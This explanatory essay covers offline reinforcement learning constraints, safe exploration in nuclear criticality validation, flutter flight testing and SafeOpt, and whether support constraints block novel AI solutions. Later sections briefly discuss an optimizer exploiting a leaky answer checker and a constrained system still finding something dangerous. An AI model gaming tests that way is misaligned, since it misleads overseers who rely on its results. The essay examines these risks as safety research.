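In the three-option example, a 95% margin leads to A. Half that margin would lead to B, the best option, and a fifth of it would lead to C, the worst. But nobody could have known from the data that half was right. At that margin, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees each interval only about 20% confidence. A company that chooses A will keep getting 0.70 and never learn that B is better.

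One way to choose the constraint strength is to train policies at several strengths and estimate from the log how well each would do, but this check is reliable mainly for policies that hardly differ from the old one. One method weights each recorded run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Over 20 decisions, a policy that doubles the probability of each action it takes gives a run with those actions a weight of 2²⁰, so the estimate depends on a handful of runs or on none. If the new policy never makes any action more than 5% more likely, the weights stay below 2.7.

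A learned value function avoids these weights but has its own settings, which are no easier to choose. Testing a candidate value function by comparing its value for each situation with the reward plus its value for the next situation can favor a false candidate over the true values, however much data is used. Suppose a coin toss leads to a reward of either 0 or 10. The true values are 5 before the toss and 0 or 10 after it. On this test, they have a squared error of 25 before the toss and 0 after it, for an average of 12.5. A false candidate with values of 5 before the toss and 2.5 or 7.5 after it has a squared error of 6.25 at both steps, so it scores better than the true values.

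Jiang and Xie explain that, for this reason, standard methods can't reliably choose between two candidate value functions even when one is exactly right. They describe a tournament method that can, but it needs a more complicated coverage assumption. Researchers often avoid the problem by testing in the simulator. Singh and colleagues, for example, took their settings from similar tasks, then used true performance to choose which stage of training to report for each method they compared.

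The choice of strength matters less when a constraint works over a wide range of strengths. *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared a support constraint with a distribution constraint at different strengths on simulated robots. The support constraint gave better results when both were strong. Loosening both a little helped, but on one dataset both methods became unstable and overestimated values when the constraints were too loose. On two other datasets, the support constraint remained more stable. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the right scale as crucial for methods that constrain the policy, and tries to set it automatically so that users don't have to tune it for each dataset.

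If an expert produced most of the log, imitation may be better than pessimism. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that, for a single choice, picking the most frequent option can approach the optimum faster than picking the one with the highest lower bound. When the best option has a coverage coefficient below 2, it makes up more than half of the data on average, so counting will usually find it.

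Someone who already has an acceptable policy can instead choose the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over it. Jiang and Xie report that the chosen policy is never worse than the existing one, as long as the true environment is among those the learner considers plausible. If the company already uses A, it would keep A under this rule, because B's lower bound is below A's upper bound.

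The remaining option is to collect more data. If B's average stayed at 0.85, 44 more trials would raise its lower bound above A's. If B's true mean were only 0.58, those trials would earn about 5 fewer units of reward in total than using A. If the true mean is 0.85, each later decision gains 0.15 over A, which would make up for a loss of that size after about 36 decisions.

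## How can the permitted region be widened safely?

In the three-option example, the company could learn about B by trying it because a bad trial only reduced its reward. Trust-region methods also find their limits by exceeding them and then pulling back. Neither approach is acceptable when a single failure could kill people. Nuclear engineers and flight test teams have long had to extend their limits without failures, and since 2015 researchers have designed search algorithms with the same aim.

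### Storing nuclear material

Anyone who stores enriched uranium has to prevent an accidental chain reaction. The key quantity is k, the number of neutrons in one generation of fissions divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself, so safe storage requires k to stay below 1.

Engineers calculate k with a simulation. They validate the simulation against critical experiments, in which laboratories arranged nuclear material so that k was about 1. If the simulation gives 0.99 for such an experiment, it has a bias of −0.01 and makes the arrangement look safer than it is. The range of conditions the experiments cover is called the area of applicability.

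The NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001) works through an example with 25 experiments. The calculated values of k average 0.99983, with an uncertainty of 0.01056. The 95/95 factor for 25 experiments is 2.292, so the lower limit is 0.99983 − 2.292 × 0.01056 = 0.9756. The analyst then subtracts a safety margin of at least 0.02 and, in this example, another 0.03 for going beyond the area of applicability, which leaves 0.9256. The calculated k of any planned arrangement, plus twice its statistical uncertainty, must stay below 0.9256.

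To justify an extension, the analyst varies only the parameter in question and looks for a trend in the bias. For example, if the experiments used one uranium compound in solution and the plant uses another, the analyst simulates both and compares them. The extra margin depends on these results and on engineering judgment. If the extension exceeds about 10% of the tested range, the guide generally calls for more experiments instead.

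A fitted trend can also supply the margin. In the same 25 experiments, the calculated k falls as the amount of hydrogen per uranium atom rises. At the highest hydrogen content, a limit that follows this trend is 0.9515 before the safety margin, compared with 0.9756 for the limit based on the average. The uncertainty around the trend line keeps growing beyond the data, so the limit becomes stricter the farther the analyst extrapolates. This covers only statistical uncertainty, and the trend line may be wrong if the physics changes outside the tested range.

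A trend can fail inside the tested range too. NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (2025) fits one line to experiments with uranium solutions and uranium metal, using the energy of the neutrons that cause fission as the only input. A solution in heavy water has a neutron energy between those of the two groups. The line predicts a bias of −0.002 for it, but the true bias is −0.0125. The difference uses up half the minimum safety margin. The heavy-water solution passed the range test because the test covered only neutron energy, and none of the fitted experiments had tested the simulation's data for heavy hydrogen.

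ANSI, the American standards institute, publishes a standard on such validations, ANSI/ANS-8.24, partly because analysts wanted criteria for extending the area of applicability. The standard warns against defining the area so broadly that irrelevant experiments dilute the bias.

### Which experiments count as evidence?

Analysts used to choose experiments by comparing materials, shapes and neutron energies. Since about 2000 they have also been able to calculate a similarity score. The method relies on the accuracy of modern simulations, which track neutrons so well that most of the bias comes from the nuclear data. These data are the measured probabilities that a neutron will cause fission, scatter or be absorbed. Two systems that depend on the same data in the same way should therefore have the same bias.

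The first step is to calculate how sensitive k is to each piece of data. A sensitivity of 0.2 means that raising a probability by 0.5% raises k by 0.1%. Multiplying the sensitivities by the uncertainties in the data gives the uncertainty in k. The similarity score is the correlation between the uncertainties of the two systems:

c_k = cov(application, experiment) / (σ_application × σ_experiment).

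Suppose an application depends on only two pieces of data, which are independent and equally uncertain, with sensitivities of 0.4 and 0.1. An experiment with sensitivities of 0.3 and 0.1 to the same data scores above 0.99, while one with sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.4 scores only 0.47.

NRC's *Sensitivity/Uncertainty Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation* (2025), written at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviews the usual thresholds for similarity scores. Oak Ridge researchers call experiments that score at least 0.9 highly similar and those between 0.8 and 0.9 marginally similar, and most of their studies use everything above 0.8. Earlier NRC guidance was stricter, describing 0.9 as a high degree of similarity and 0.95 as a very high one. In one case, two experiments with uranium fuel rods in water scored 0.885 and 0.644 for similarity to a storage cask for spent reactor fuel.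 Only the first would count as evidence, even though both belong to the same general category.

If no experiment reaches 0.8, the report suggests using the most similar ones and adding a penalty. For a container of uranium hexafluoride, it calculates the penalty assuming no experiment had tested the fluorine data. The uncertainty in those data causes an uncertainty of 0.00077 in k, and doubling this for 95% confidence gives a penalty of about 0.0015.

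The score is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimates used to compute it. Early assessments found a few experiments with mixed uranium and plutonium fuel that scored above 0.8 for a spent-fuel system. None did after the uncertainty estimates were updated, and some did again with a later set of estimates, although the experiments hadn't changed. An experiment can also score high even if it lacks a strong neutron absorber that keeps the system safe. Such an absorber captures nearly every neutron that reaches it, so a small change in its data barely affects k.

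### Flying faster in steps

An aircraft's wings can flutter at high speed, meaning the airflow feeds energy into a vibration that may tear the structure apart. Engineers use the damping ratio to measure how close the wings are to fluttering. At a ratio of 0.04, a vibration loses about 22% of its amplitude in each cycle. At zero it continues indefinitely, and below zero it grows.

*A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) reports that early pilots flew to top speed to see whether the aircraft held together. In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe began deliberately shaking aircraft at gradually increasing speeds and plotting how strongly they responded. His method worked on several aircraft until a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed in 1938, probably because the equipment for shaking it and recording the response was inadequate.

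Today engineers estimate the damping at each speed and extrapolate the trend to decide whether the next speed is safe. *Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data* (Dimitriadis and Cooper, 2001) describes this as the most common approach, and *A Co-Kriging-Based Flutter Boundary Prediction Method* (Chao, Wu and Yang, 2026) still does.

Schaefer, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft*, describe an unusually complete example. The X-56A is a remotely piloted NASA aircraft with very flexible wings and a control system that can suppress flutter. Over 31 flights, the team extended its speed range from 60 to 120 knots, in steps of 10 knots at first and 5 knots near the predicted flutter speed. At each new speed they did the following:

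1. They moved the outer control surfaces briefly to shake the wings, and continued only if the damping ratio with the control system on was above 0.04.
2. The pilot checked that the aircraft was easy to control.
3. The team measured how much error the control system could tolerate before becoming unstable, and estimated the same margin for the next speed. If either was too small, they retuned the system.
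4. They fitted a model to the flight data and used it to update the predicted flutter speed.

Predictions of the flutter speed from low-speed data alone were far off, but those made 10 knots below flutter were accurate to within 1 knot. Flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel and 114 knots with a full tank.

To confirm this, the team briefly froze the control surfaces in flight and watched the vibration. About 2 knots beyond the flutter speed, the vibration approached the test limits by its third cycle, and the team stopped these tests there. Testers stop expanding an ordinary aircraft's speed range much earlier. Mobility Engineering's *Flight Test System for Accurately Predicting Flutter* (2016) places the limit at the speed where the engines can't push the aircraft any faster, or where the damping trend suggests that flutter may be near, with a 15% margin. With flutter at 111 knots,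 a limit 15% lower would be about 94 knots.

An aircraft can show good damping in a test and still be unsafe. In one 1950s test, moving the rudder produced no flutter, but firing small rockets, which shook the structure harder, produced flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a small aircraft, the Transavia PL12/T-400, passed its flutter test but later shook violently in rough weather, which excited it more than the test had. Kehoe adds that damping trends can't be extrapolated accurately and that an aircraft may go from stable to unstable within a few knots.

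### SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey, calls it the first algorithm of its type and notes that the number of failures it allows is zero. It begins with a set of points known to be safe and models the unknown function with a Gaussian process, which gives every point a lower and an upper confidence bound. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

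1. Measure one point in the safe set and update the bounds.
2. Add every point x for which some safe point z satisfies l(z) − L × distance(x, z) ≥ h. Here l is the lower bound, h is the lowest acceptable value, and L is the most the function can change per unit of distance.
3. Mark the safe points that could still be the best, and the "expanders", which are safe points where a good enough result would prove some new point safe.
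4. Choose the marked point with the widest confidence interval as the next one to measure.

Suppose the farmer can't afford any loss, so h = 0. The gain at x = 3 is 21, measurements are exact, and the farmer knows that the gain changes by at most 14 per unit of fertilizer for amounts up to 12. Every amount up to 3 + 21/14 = 4.5 must therefore be safe. The table shows what happens if the farmer always tries the largest permitted amount, first with this correct limit on the rate of change and then with a limit of 7, the steepest change in the original two measurements.

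| Trial | x, if L = 14 | Gain | x, if L = 7 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 24.75 | 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 16.4 | 10.2 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 8.1 | – | – |
| 5 | 9.7 | 3.0 | – | – |

With the correct limit, the steps get shorter as the gain approaches zero, and the farmer never reaches x = 10, where losses begin. The best amount, 5, is well inside the safe set. With the limit of 7, the third trial loses money. The gain never changed by more than 7 per unit between any two earlier trials, so the farmer could not have learned from them that the limit was wrong.

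*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety conditions and proves that the safe set grows as far as it can at the chosen accuracy. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty at the marked points, and the total information available is bounded, so after a finite number of measurements either a new point qualifies as safe or no further expansion is possible. If the smoothness and noise assumptions hold, the algorithm finds, with high probability, nearly the best point it can reach through safe steps.

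The search may be unable to reach a better point. Suppose amounts above 14 gave a gain of 60, but everything between 10 and 14 lost money. When the rule in step 2 uses a safe point z to show that some x is safe, it also shows that every point between them is safe. So if L is correct, the rule can't use a point below 10 to show that anything above 14 is safe, however many measurements the farmer makes. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to controlling thermoacoustic systems, mentions the same problem. With several inputs, the search can sometimes go around an unsafe region. Otherwise, someone has to supply a safe starting point on the other side.

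### Drones and changing situations

L is rarely known in practice. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) therefore drops it and accepts any point whose own lower confidence bound is above the threshold. In experiments, this version safely tuned the controller of a real four-rotor drone without human intervention. However, the settings of the Gaussian process still assume how smooth the function is. If they make it look smoother than it is, the bounds are too narrow and the algorithm can accept an unsafe point.

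Later methods differ in how they divide measurements between enlarging the safe set and improving the result. StageOpt expands the safe set first and optimizes afterwards. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) combines the two goals because pursuing either alone is inefficient. A search that only expands the safe set takes many measurements at its border, while one that only looks for the optimum may stop expanding the set before it includes a better safe point.

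A robot must also be able to travel safely between the points it tests. The floor of a steep pit may be harmless, but a robot there might be unable to climb out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) accepts a situation only if the robot can reach it safely and return. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this to robots whose actions have uncertain results. In each round, it makes a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of which situations are safe. It removes from both estimates any situation from which the robot might not get back to the current safe set, and then any that the robot might not reach safely. The robot uses the two remaining sets to decide where to collect data next.

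### Warning signs and gradual change

All three practices need a quantity that gets worse before anything fails. For aircraft it is damping, and for SafeOpt it is the measured distance from the safety threshold. In nuclear storage it is k, but engineers usually calculate k for a new arrangement instead of measuring it. The warning therefore depends on experiments done elsewhere, so they put much effort into deciding which experiments are similar enough to the new arrangement.

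The warning also has to appear more than one step before the limit. On the X-56A, the damping of the critical vibration, with the control system's effect removed, began to fall at about 100 knots and reached zero at 111 to 114 knots. Steps of 5 knots allowed at least two measurements in between. A step from 95 to 115 knots would have skipped the warning.

The Toronto concrete tests met only one of these two conditions. Each specimen gave good evidence about the next size up, but individual slabs broke with little warning. Engineers could therefore extend the formula safely only in a laboratory, where failure was acceptable.

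## Do support constraints rule out the new solutions wanted from advanced AI?

The methods in the previous section widen the permitted region in small steps, starting from points that are already safe. But many people hope advanced AI will find solutions far from anything on record, such as a drug that works in a new way or a proof that mathematicians have sought for decades. A rule that keeps the search near existing data might exclude these solutions.

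### The novelty dilemma

*Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes the problem for protein design. A designer who only wants a new sequence, perhaps to avoid a patent, can keep the function of a known protein. Designing a protein to do something that no measured protein does requires searching away from the data, where a learned model is least reliable. The designer has to extrapolate to find anything new there, but trusting the model too far is likely to produce useless designs.

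How much this matters depends on how new the goal is. Raising a protein's melting point by one degree takes only a short step from the data, and Fannjiang and Listgarten think machine learning may already be close to reliable for modest goals. They use the term "radical novelty" for goals such as an enzyme for a reaction unlike any that known proteins catalyze. If every measured protein has zero activity, the measurements contain no information about which changes would increase it. They discuss building biological knowledge into the model as one remedy. The Canadian concrete formula held at four meters for a similar reason.

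A weak pull toward known designs may reduce novelty only slightly. In *CAD-Prompted Generative Models*, Chong, Rayan and colleagues (2024) studied a program that draws bicycles from written descriptions. Such programs often draw impossible bicycles, for example with triangular wheels. They also gave the program a picture of a workable bicycle and varied that picture's weight from 0.35 to 1. Ten people rated each of the 420 drawings. In general, making the bicycles more feasible made them less novel. But at a weight of 0.35, the lowest available, the bicycles looked significantly more feasible than those drawn from text alone, and just as novel. The raters judged only appearance, so some of these bicycles might still not work.

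### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles in the board game Go, four games to one. After the match, Google wrote that, based on its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win it, had the same odds. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, calls move 37 pivotal and quotes Lee as saying the program was surely creative.

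A support threshold of 1%, measured against human play, would have forbidden both moves. AlphaGo's designers did use human games, but not as a limit. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the version that beat the European champion in October 2015. They trained a network on 30 million positions from human games, and it predicted the human's next move correctly 57% of the time. The program looks ahead through possible continuations, and in each position s it explores the move a with the highest value of

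Q(s, a) + u(s, a), with u(s, a) ∝ P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average result the search has found for the move so far, P is the network's estimate of how likely a human is to play it, and N is how often the search has already tried it. Suppose P is 0.3 for one move and 0.0001 for another. The rare move starts with a bonus u that is 3,000 times smaller, and the two bonuses become equal once the search has tried the common move 2,999 times. With further tries both bonuses shrink toward zero, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. The human data affect which moves the search tries first but don't limit which move it can finally choose.

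Imitating humans also made the search better. A second network, improved by reinforcement learning in games against itself, won more than 80% of its games against the imitator, but the complete program played better when it used the imitator for P. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

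AlphaGo could safely explore unusual moves because it had the exact rules of Go. It could simulate a game to the end, where the rules determine the winner, so trying a bad move in simulation wasted only computing time.

### Conservative concepts

Around the same time, some AI safety researchers proposed deliberately keeping advanced systems close to familiar examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the idea with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, and 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest category that fits is all odd numbers, but this also includes 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative still. A category containing only 3, 5, 13 and 19 is the most conservative, but it permits nothing new.

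The article then gives the example of an AI system asked to make a burrito. A system that learns the simplest rule for telling burritos from other things might make a poisonous one, because the rule doesn't exclude poison. Adding an example of a poisoned burrito may exclude that poison but not others. A conservative concept would exclude all poisons by staying close to the good examples, none of which were poisonous. A conservative planner would also use familiar methods, such as buying ingredients and cooking them instead of building a molecular machine to assemble the burrito.

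Taylor and colleagues (2016) give a similar example. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers should make a fairly average one, not a minuscule one that is cheaper to produce and technically qualifies. But if its concept of a screwdriver is too narrow, the concept covers only the 10,000 originals, and the system can't make any screwdriver at all. Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that there is a natural stopping point between the simplest concept and the narrowest. The distance and density tests for data with many inputs don't have a natural stopping point.

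One objection to support constraints is that the most valuable plans are often unusual, while ordinary solutions don't require advanced AI. In his article, Yudkowsky accepts that an unusual plan may be better, for example because it has fewer side effects, and suggests that the system could flag the unusual step for a person to check. This helps only if the person can judge the step, which is hardest when the step is really new. He also warns that a strong optimizer may find something dangerous that still counts as conservative. The silent teacher, which stayed within its KL budget, was a mild example of this.

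### Ordinary steps in an unusual plan

Marking individual steps suggests that applying the constraint to each step instead of to the whole plan could reduce the conflict. Suppose a plan has 40 steps, and the behavior policy takes each of them half the time. No step is unusual, but the policy would follow the complete plan only about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. An optimizer could still choose this plan if the constraint required each step to be one the policy takes at least 1% of the time. The courier who combined parts of recorded routes did the same thing on a smaller scale.

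A limit on total KL divergence has nearly the opposite effect. A policy that always follows the 40-step plan has a divergence of 40 ln 2, or about 28 nats, from the behavior policy. A program that plays like a human except for one move, which it is certain to play and a human would play 1 time in 10,000, has a divergence of only 9.2 nats. A limit of 10 nats would therefore permit move 37 but not the 40-step plan, while a 1% threshold at each step does the reverse.

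The probability of a whole plan is a poor measure of how strange it is, because every long plan is improbable. If each word of a 1,000-word letter has a probability of one half, the whole letter has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, even if it is dull. A threshold can apply to each step instead, but what it allows then depends on what counts as a step. If AlphaGo had chosen its 1-in-10,000 move by answering 14 yes-or-no questions, and a human would have given each answer with a probability of about 0.52, the threshold would have allowed the move because no single answer was rare.

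A more serious weakness is that familiar steps can combine into an unfamiliar and harmful whole. People often pour bleach or a cleaner containing ammonia into a bucket, but the two together release a toxic gas. A step rule can prevent this only if it accounts for what is already in the bucket and its data include how people act in that situation. The slightly smaller insulin doses in the diabetes simulation added up in a similar way.

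In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues tested how far skill at single steps carries over to combinations. They trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter language model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of operations. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences, while training on sequences generally helped with both. In tasks where several lines of calculation split and later merge, both versions were almost perfect at single operations, but the version trained only on single operations soon dropped to nearly zero accuracy on the complete tasks as they grew longer.

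He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 30 steps without error only 74% of the time. Earlier steps also produce intermediate results that single-step training never included. These were failures of skill, not of safety, but both reasons also apply to inferring that a plan is safe because each step is safe. A rule about individual steps therefore also needs a check on the situations the plan leads to, or on the plan's outcome.

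Rules about steps can also help a model explore. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that training gradually suppressed rare uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Rewarding randomness in general made training collapse even sooner, because it also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost". The paper's method treats a token as noise if its probability is less than 2% of the most likely token's, and protects other rare tokens from suppression. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.2% on five mathematics tests, 2.7 points better than earlier methods.

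### Does training take language models beyond their starting point?

Language models give the most direct evidence on whether an optimizer can find solutions that its starting policy lacks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model gets a reward when a program confirms its answer, for example by comparing it with a known result. Researchers compare the trained model with the base model, the model before this training, by their pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries.

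*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first try, but base models solved more when given many tries. On one test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 tries. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did add new lines of reasoning.

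A language model's exact support includes nearly every text, so *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measures empirical support instead. This is the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability s, a question is in the empirical support for n tries with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 1/10,000 and n = 8,192, this probability is 56%.

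Wu and colleagues applied this measure to ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues had trained with unusually long reinforcement learning in 2025. The base model and the second version of ProRL solved 2,388 of the same questions, and neither solved another 793. ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model did not, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did. Luck affects whether a rare success appears in the sample, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

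Coverage can stay the same while a model becomes far more useful. In one set of puzzles, the model must color the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same color. On a hard version, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first try, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 tries at each. On another task, about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first try and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 tries ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

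The training method also matters. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of problems in two ways. Supervised tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, maintained or increased the number of questions it could solve in 256 tries on all six tests. Reinforcement learning reduced that number on four of the six. On the Minerva test, the reinforcement learning version was ahead on the first try, by 41% to 36%. After 256 tries, it solved 55% of the questions, compared with 67% for the supervised version and 63% for the base model. Supervised tuning gives the model outside information in the form of written solutions, while in reinforcement learning the model learns only from answers it produces itself.

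The limit in these experiments comes from sampling, not from a support constraint, because an exact support constraint would rule out no answers here. If a correct answer appears once in 10,000 tries and training draws eight answers per problem, only about one round in 1,250 will include a correct answer. In the other rounds, GRPO teaches the model nothing about the problem, because when every answer in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average and the update is zero (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*).

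### Evidence that training can add something new

Liu and colleagues were more optimistic about ProRL. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they reported sustained expansion on some hard programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, and plateaus on others. Wu and colleagues' results partly support this. On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of tries they show, and 39 of the 48 questions it gained were outside mathematics. The two groups disagree more about how much the exceptions matter than about what happened on individual tasks.

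*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can add new abilities while total coverage falls. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries on average, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, but it still concentrates the model on a few favored solutions. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, its first-try accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

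The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed. These updates can only make the failed answers less likely, which leaves more probability for others. Pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. With ordinary training, too, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model could never solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would fail all 256 times in 77% of cases.

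Cai and colleagues added a little outside help to reinforcement learning. In each round, they found problems that a model could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 tries, and gave it written solutions to 20 of them before continuing with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the average pass@256 of five models was 9.8 points higher than at the start, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. A few dozen well-chosen examples can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a way to preserve the base model's coverage, but says that expanding it takes other methods, such as learning from a stronger model, search or tools.

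New combinations of old skills are another source of expansion. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems built by combining existing ones, and pass@k improved at every model size. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyze mathematically when rewards for final answers alone can teach a model to combine steps it already knows. Their theory depends on the ratio

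P(correct answer, given this step) / P(correct answer, given any other step).

Suppose a model doing a sum reaches the right answer 6% of the time when it carries a particular digit correctly, and 2% of the time when it doesn't. The ratio is 3, and training makes the correct step more likely. When the correct steps have a large enough advantage throughout, the number of updates grows only with the square of the number of steps. Otherwise, learning can take exponential time or settle on a wrong combination of steps. A poor base model can cause the second failure.

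In this analysis, the model keeps trying each problem until an answer passes. The failed attempts don't count as updates, but they can still take up most of the computation. If only one sequence of 40 fifty-fifty choices passes the test, the first success takes about a trillion attempts on average. Training can find a combination that the base model would almost never produce, but it usually needs partial successes along the way.

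Studies of the networks' internals also have mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's final outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The two studies examined different features, so both results may be right.

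### When an exact checker is available

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to the burrito example by distinguishing between hoping that a system will generalize a concept as intended and defining success by a test people can run (Christiano, 2016). When success is defined by such a test, a system that can recognize a definite burrito already has a reliable way to pass, so a separate rule about staying close to examples adds little.

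Mathematicians can check a proof with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The rules are the same for unusual proofs as for familiar ones. Apart from bugs in the program, there are no errors for an optimizer to exploit, so the search doesn't have to stay close to existing proofs to produce correct ones.

Suppose an AI system produced a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can lead to infinite speeds. Its correctness would not depend on how the developers trained the system, including whether they kept it close to a reference policy.

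A proof assistant checks only the formal statement it receives, so a person still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem. It also can't check whether the mathematics describes the physical world. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the equations would stop being accurate long before any speed became infinite. The proof would establish a fact about the equations, including in conditions where they no longer describe water.

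A search can exploit a less exact test by finding wrong answers that the test accepts. Suppose one answer in 10 billion is correct, and a test wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in a million. For every correct answer that passes, about 10,000 incorrect ones pass too, and a longer search doesn't improve that ratio. Wu and colleagues warn that even rare errors in the test can matter when a model gets thousands of tries, especially if the test checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues checked for this problem by reading the reasoning behind some of the base model's rarest successes. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the model had solved in fewer than 5% of its tries.

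Checking a system's results also doesn't check what it does while searching for them. An agent that can use the internet may need limits on its actions even when its final proof needs none.

### When the only check is another model

No program can confirm that a new drug will be safe or that an economic policy will work, so designers have to rely on a simulation or a learned predictor. They still face the dilemma described by Fannjiang and Listgarten. A good prediction is weak evidence outside the domain where the model has been validated. If the optimizer stays within that domain, it can find new combinations of familiar parts, to the extent that the model has been checked on such combinations, but it can't find a solution that depends on untested conditions.

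When failures do little harm, experiments can extend the region where the model is valid. A laboratory loses little more than the test when a protein doesn't fold, so designers can make a batch of unusual candidates, measure them and add the results to the data. Fannjiang and Listgarten treat this as placing bets. With a fixed number of tests, the designer wants the best chance that at least one protein succeeds, and estimates of the model's uncertainty help show how risky each choice is. When even one failure is unacceptable, the search, like SafeOpt, may never reach a better region that lies beyond an unsafe one.

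A single project can need support constraints for some questions and not for others. A proof assistant can confirm that a nuclear reactor's control software meets its specification, however unusual the code is. But predicting whether meeting the specification keeps the fuel cool requires a model of the critical heat flux, so a search for better fuel designs has to stay within the conditions that experiments have covered until new experiments extend them.
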